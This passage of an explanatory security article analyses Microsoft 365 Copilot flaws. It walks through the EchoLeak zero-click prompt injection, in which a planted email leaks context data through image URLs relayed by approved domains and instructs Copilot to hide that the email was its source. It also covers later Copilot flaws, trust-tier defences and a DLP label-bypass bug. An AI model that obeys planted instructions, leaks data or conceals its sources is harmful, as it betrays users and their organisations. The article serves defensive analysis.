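Microsoft had controls on Copilot's answers too. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. A link also needs a click, so the researchers switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but some Microsoft services on those domains would fetch an outside address on request, and so could pass the data on. A SharePoint service worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, while a Teams service needed no action from the victim.

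Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email. But the email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot followed it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image or link.

The attack had to get past every control on links and images, so one firm control could have stopped the automatic theft. If no approved service had relayed outside requests, the browser would have blocked the image. The version with a link would still have worked on anyone who clicked it.

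Reddy and Gujral describe the email as causing Copilot to retrieve internal files, but Ravia's account supports a narrower claim. The attack could leak whatever was already in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched for the user's question, and details such as the user's name and organisation. An email retrieved for a question about leave would therefore mostly share a prompt with documents about leave, unless the user had discussed something more sensitive earlier in the conversation. Covering many topics in the email made it more likely to be retrieved and widened the range of documents the attacker might reach.

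### Severity, repair and known harm

Microsoft scored the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an easy, remote attack that requires no account and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's is higher because it also reflects effects beyond the vulnerable component and the attacker's ability to alter some data.

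Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) reported that customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the patch.

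Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but he doesn't explain how it checked. A victim would have had little to report, so Microsoft's assurance depends mostly on whatever records it holds of Copilot's activity.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. That is an overstatement, since the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products. The newer part, which Ravia emphasises, is that the victim didn't have to click anything or direct the assistant to a malicious page.

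Willison attributes such thefts to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Other Copilot flaws have involved the same combination. TechInformed reports that in January 2026 the security company Varonis described a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. In June, SearchLeak, another Varonis discovery, affected the business version again through crafted web addresses. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists emails and authentication codes among the data at risk. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies SearchLeak as command injection. Microsoft patched both SearchLeak and the January flaw.

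### Separating sources by trust

Reddy and Gujral propose separating outside text from internal text in the prompt. The application would mark an outside email as external and instruct the model not to follow commands in it. Marking can help, as Spotlighting did when it halved KidnapRAG's average success rate, but the planted instructions stay in the prompt, and the model may still follow them.

Their other main proposal, provenance-based access control, uses a document's origin to decide whether it may enter the prompt. The application sorts sources into trust tiers and answers each question from one tier only. It uses internal sources by default and outside sources only when the user explicitly asks for them. If the employee asks about holiday, the stranger's email is not among the candidates, however many topics it covers. A search can apply this rule by filtering on an origin label attached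 to each chunk, just as it applies a condition on the tenant.

A strict single-tier rule is most limiting for questions that need both external and internal sources. For example, a purchasing manager might ask whether the delivery date in a supplier's latest email matches the contract. Copilot could not compare them under the rule, because the email comes from outside and the contract is an internal file. An exception for such requests would restore the feature, but it would again put outside text beside internal files. An attacker posing as a supplier could target those questions, although with far fewer opportunities than with a shared pool.

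| Arrangement | Can outside email and internal files share a prompt? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One pool, with outside text marked | Yes | The model may still follow planted instructions |
| Internal by default, outside text on request | Only when the user asks for both | Some answers miss relevant email |
| One trust tier per conversation | No | Copilot can't compare an email with an internal file |
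| One pool, with no outside links or images in answers | Yes | Users lose useful links, and data may have other ways out |

The single-tier rule has to cover the whole conversation, because earlier answers stay in the model's context. Otherwise the employee could ask for a summary of an outside email and then ask about an internal project, and the second prompt would contain text from both. Ravia says that EchoLeak worked in multi-turn conversations as well as in single questions.

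An origin label also depends on an accurate record of where the text came from. If a colleague forwards the stranger's email or saves a supplier's document to SharePoint, a rule that checks only the sender or the storage location would treat the text as trusted, because the sender is now an employee or the file is now internal. To prevent this, the outside label would have to stay with the text when someone forwards or copies it, which is difficult once people paste passages into new documents.

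Reddy and Gujral didn't test any of these defences, and their table of which defence stops which step is theoretical, although they refer at one point to "our tests". According to the table, separation by origin doesn't stop the final zero-click theft, but they write elsewhere that EchoLeak fails by design if outside email is never used to answer questions about internal projects. Both can be true if each step in the table is considered in isolation, because separating sources can't stop an image from loading once the sensitive data is in its address.

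They add checks on answers, including a strict list of approved domains and a request for the user's consent before Copilot contacts an outside site. Citing press reports, they say Microsoft has since let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some situations and has begun to strip certain links and images from incoming content. Removing links helps block known ways of sending data out, while restricting outside communications addresses the mixing of sources.

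### Confidential emails in two folders

Companies can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or file and set up a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes items with that label from Copilot. An HR manager could then keep Copilot from using her draft email about the redundancy plan while still using Copilot for other work.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat began summarising labelled emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders even when a policy excluded them. Tony Redmond's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up these items. Other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 but didn't disclose how many organisations it had affected. Redmond put the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million.

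| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem, according to Redmond |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues a service alert, identifies a code error and starts deploying a fix |
| About 10 February | Microsoft gives 21 January as the start date and continues the rollout |
| 18 February | The news site BleepingComputer brings the fault to wider attention, and Microsoft contacts some affected users |
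| 20 February | Microsoft says the fix has reached most affected environments |

The technology news site The Stack, which saw Microsoft's log of alerts, found that engineers had begun to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but the fix took much longer to reach every customer. The first alert said Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't make clear that Copilot was bypassing a data protection policy, which may explain why few people noticed for two weeks. Some administrators did notice, and Banerjee (2026) asked about it on Microsoft's support forum on 12 February in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*.

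VentureBeat describes a four-week exposure starting on 21 January, but the start and end dates are both uncertain. The Stack couldn't establish whether 21 January was the day Microsoft introduced the fault or the day customers first reported it, and Redmond didn't know whether the fault had existed from the beginning. The fix reached customers at different times. Redmond's organisation already had it when he ran his test, while others were still waiting on 20 February.

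### Permission to read and permission to process

Microsoft told The Stack that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The user had written the emails and stored them in Outlook's desktop program, and Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact. It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails and said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide.

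If this account is correct, the fault was much less serious than EchoLeak, since it showed a user her own emails and sent nothing to an outsider. But the exclusion policy, unlike an access rule, determines whether Copilot may process an email for someone who is allowed to read it. The HR manager could read her own draft but had told Copilot not to use it. Microsoft's claim that data protection policies remained intact is therefore hard to accept, unless it means only that the fault didn't change the policies themselves.

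Suppose she asks Copilot to draft a reply to staff about unused holiday, and the reply includes a sentence from her confidential draft about what happens to holiday after redundancy. If she sends it without noticing that sentence, all the staff learn about the plan, even though no access control has failed, because she was allowed to read the draft.

The policy also limits the damage from planted instructions by keeping confidential emails out of the model's context, because an attack like EchoLeak can take only what is in that context. The fault removed this protection for emails in the two folders, though nobody has reported an attacker exploiting it.

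*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) treats the incident as a policy enforcement failure and a compliance risk, even though users saw only what they could already open. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist quoted in The Stack, argues that executives believe a label satisfies their duty of care, when the protection depends on the provider's latest code update. VentureBeat reports that the UK's National Health Service was among the affected organisations and logged the incident.

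Redmond was critical but more measured. He considered the exposure of drafts a breach of the policy, but a less important one because drafts are personal to the user and nobody else has received them. He also questioned Microsoft's testing, since confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items and a basic test would have included that folder. In a later article, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026), he dismissed some of the online criticism as rubbish.

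That article covers another limit, which Microsoft had built into the policy. The exclusion had applied only to labelled Office files stored inside Microsoft 365, not to those on a local drive or in another company's cloud storage. Microsoft announced in a notice to customers, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), that the exclusion would apply wherever the files were stored, and later scheduled the rollout to begin in mid-April. This change was separate from the fix for the two folders, but both gaps had let Copilot use documents despite their labels.

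### What customers can find out from outside

The two failures call for different repairs. In EchoLeak, the classifier passed a hostile email that looked ordinary, and the output controls let data out by a route that complied with their rules. A better classifier or stricter output rules would have made the attack harder. In the label failure, the emails were genuine and correctly labelled, but the exclusion didn't take effect in two folders. Training a model to recognise confidential text would have been the wrong response, because the labels already identified it.

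The two failures had different consequences, although VentureBeat says their outcome was identical. An attacker could use EchoLeak to obtain confidential data, while the label failure returned emails to their author. VentureBeat also says, more plausibly, that customers' security tools detected neither failure because both happened inside Microsoft's service. Those tools mostly monitor employees' computers and network traffic, and neither failure needed a malicious program on the employee's computer.

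Outsiders can't tell whether the label check in the two folders failed to run or ran incorrectly. The emails may have reached the model by a route that had no check. The search index may have lacked labels for messages the user had written in Outlook's desktop program. The check may also have run with a rule that wrongly exempted a user's own messages. All three explanations fit Microsoft's description of a code issue, and its later reference to a configuration update doesn't show which is correct. Redmond asked Microsoft for a post-incident report explaining what had happened.

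In his own test, he sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented project, then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because it was sensitive. This suggests that the search can find an excluded email and that a later check withholds the text. But the index might instead hold only a few details of such emails, and a model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence about the software around it.

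Ravia attributes the classifier's failure in EchoLeak to the email's wording, but here too outsiders can't confirm whether the classifier read the whole email, each retrieved chunk or only the beginning. They also can't tell whether Copilot reranked the candidates. A cross-encoder might have scored the email's chunks low, but the demonstration succeeded, so any such stage didn't stop them.

Anyone can inspect the source code of Spring AI and ChromaDB, compare two versions and check whether a fix works. Copilot customers receive changes automatically and can't examine the previous version. They can only test the service's behaviour, as Redmond did.

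Such a test has to cover each folder separately. Suppose 30 of the HR manager's 100 labelled emails are in Sent Items and Drafts. Copilot could have used those 30 during the fault, but a test with 100 labelled messages in her inbox would have found no errors. Placing one labelled message with an invented project name in every folder would have revealed the problem using far fewer. The test should also cover attachments, shared mailboxes and files in each storage location, because any of them might follow a different route to the model.

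VentureBeat recommends running such tests monthly and using Restricted Content Discovery, a feature that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. VentureBeat says the feature works whether the cause is a bug or a planted instruction. That is plausible for SharePoint files, and the feature would reduce what an attack like EchoLeak could reach. But it wouldn't have helped with the label failure, because the affected emails were in Outlook.

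Vasil Michev, a volunteer expert who answered Banerjee on the forum, wrote that nothing protects customers from a provider's code changes, and that this is true of online services generally. He suggested that worried customers consider encrypting data with their own keys. That probably wouldn't have prevented this fault, because Microsoft's service normally needs to use the key to process email. A monthly test wouldn't prevent a fault either, and a fault introduced the day after a test could go undetected for almost a month.
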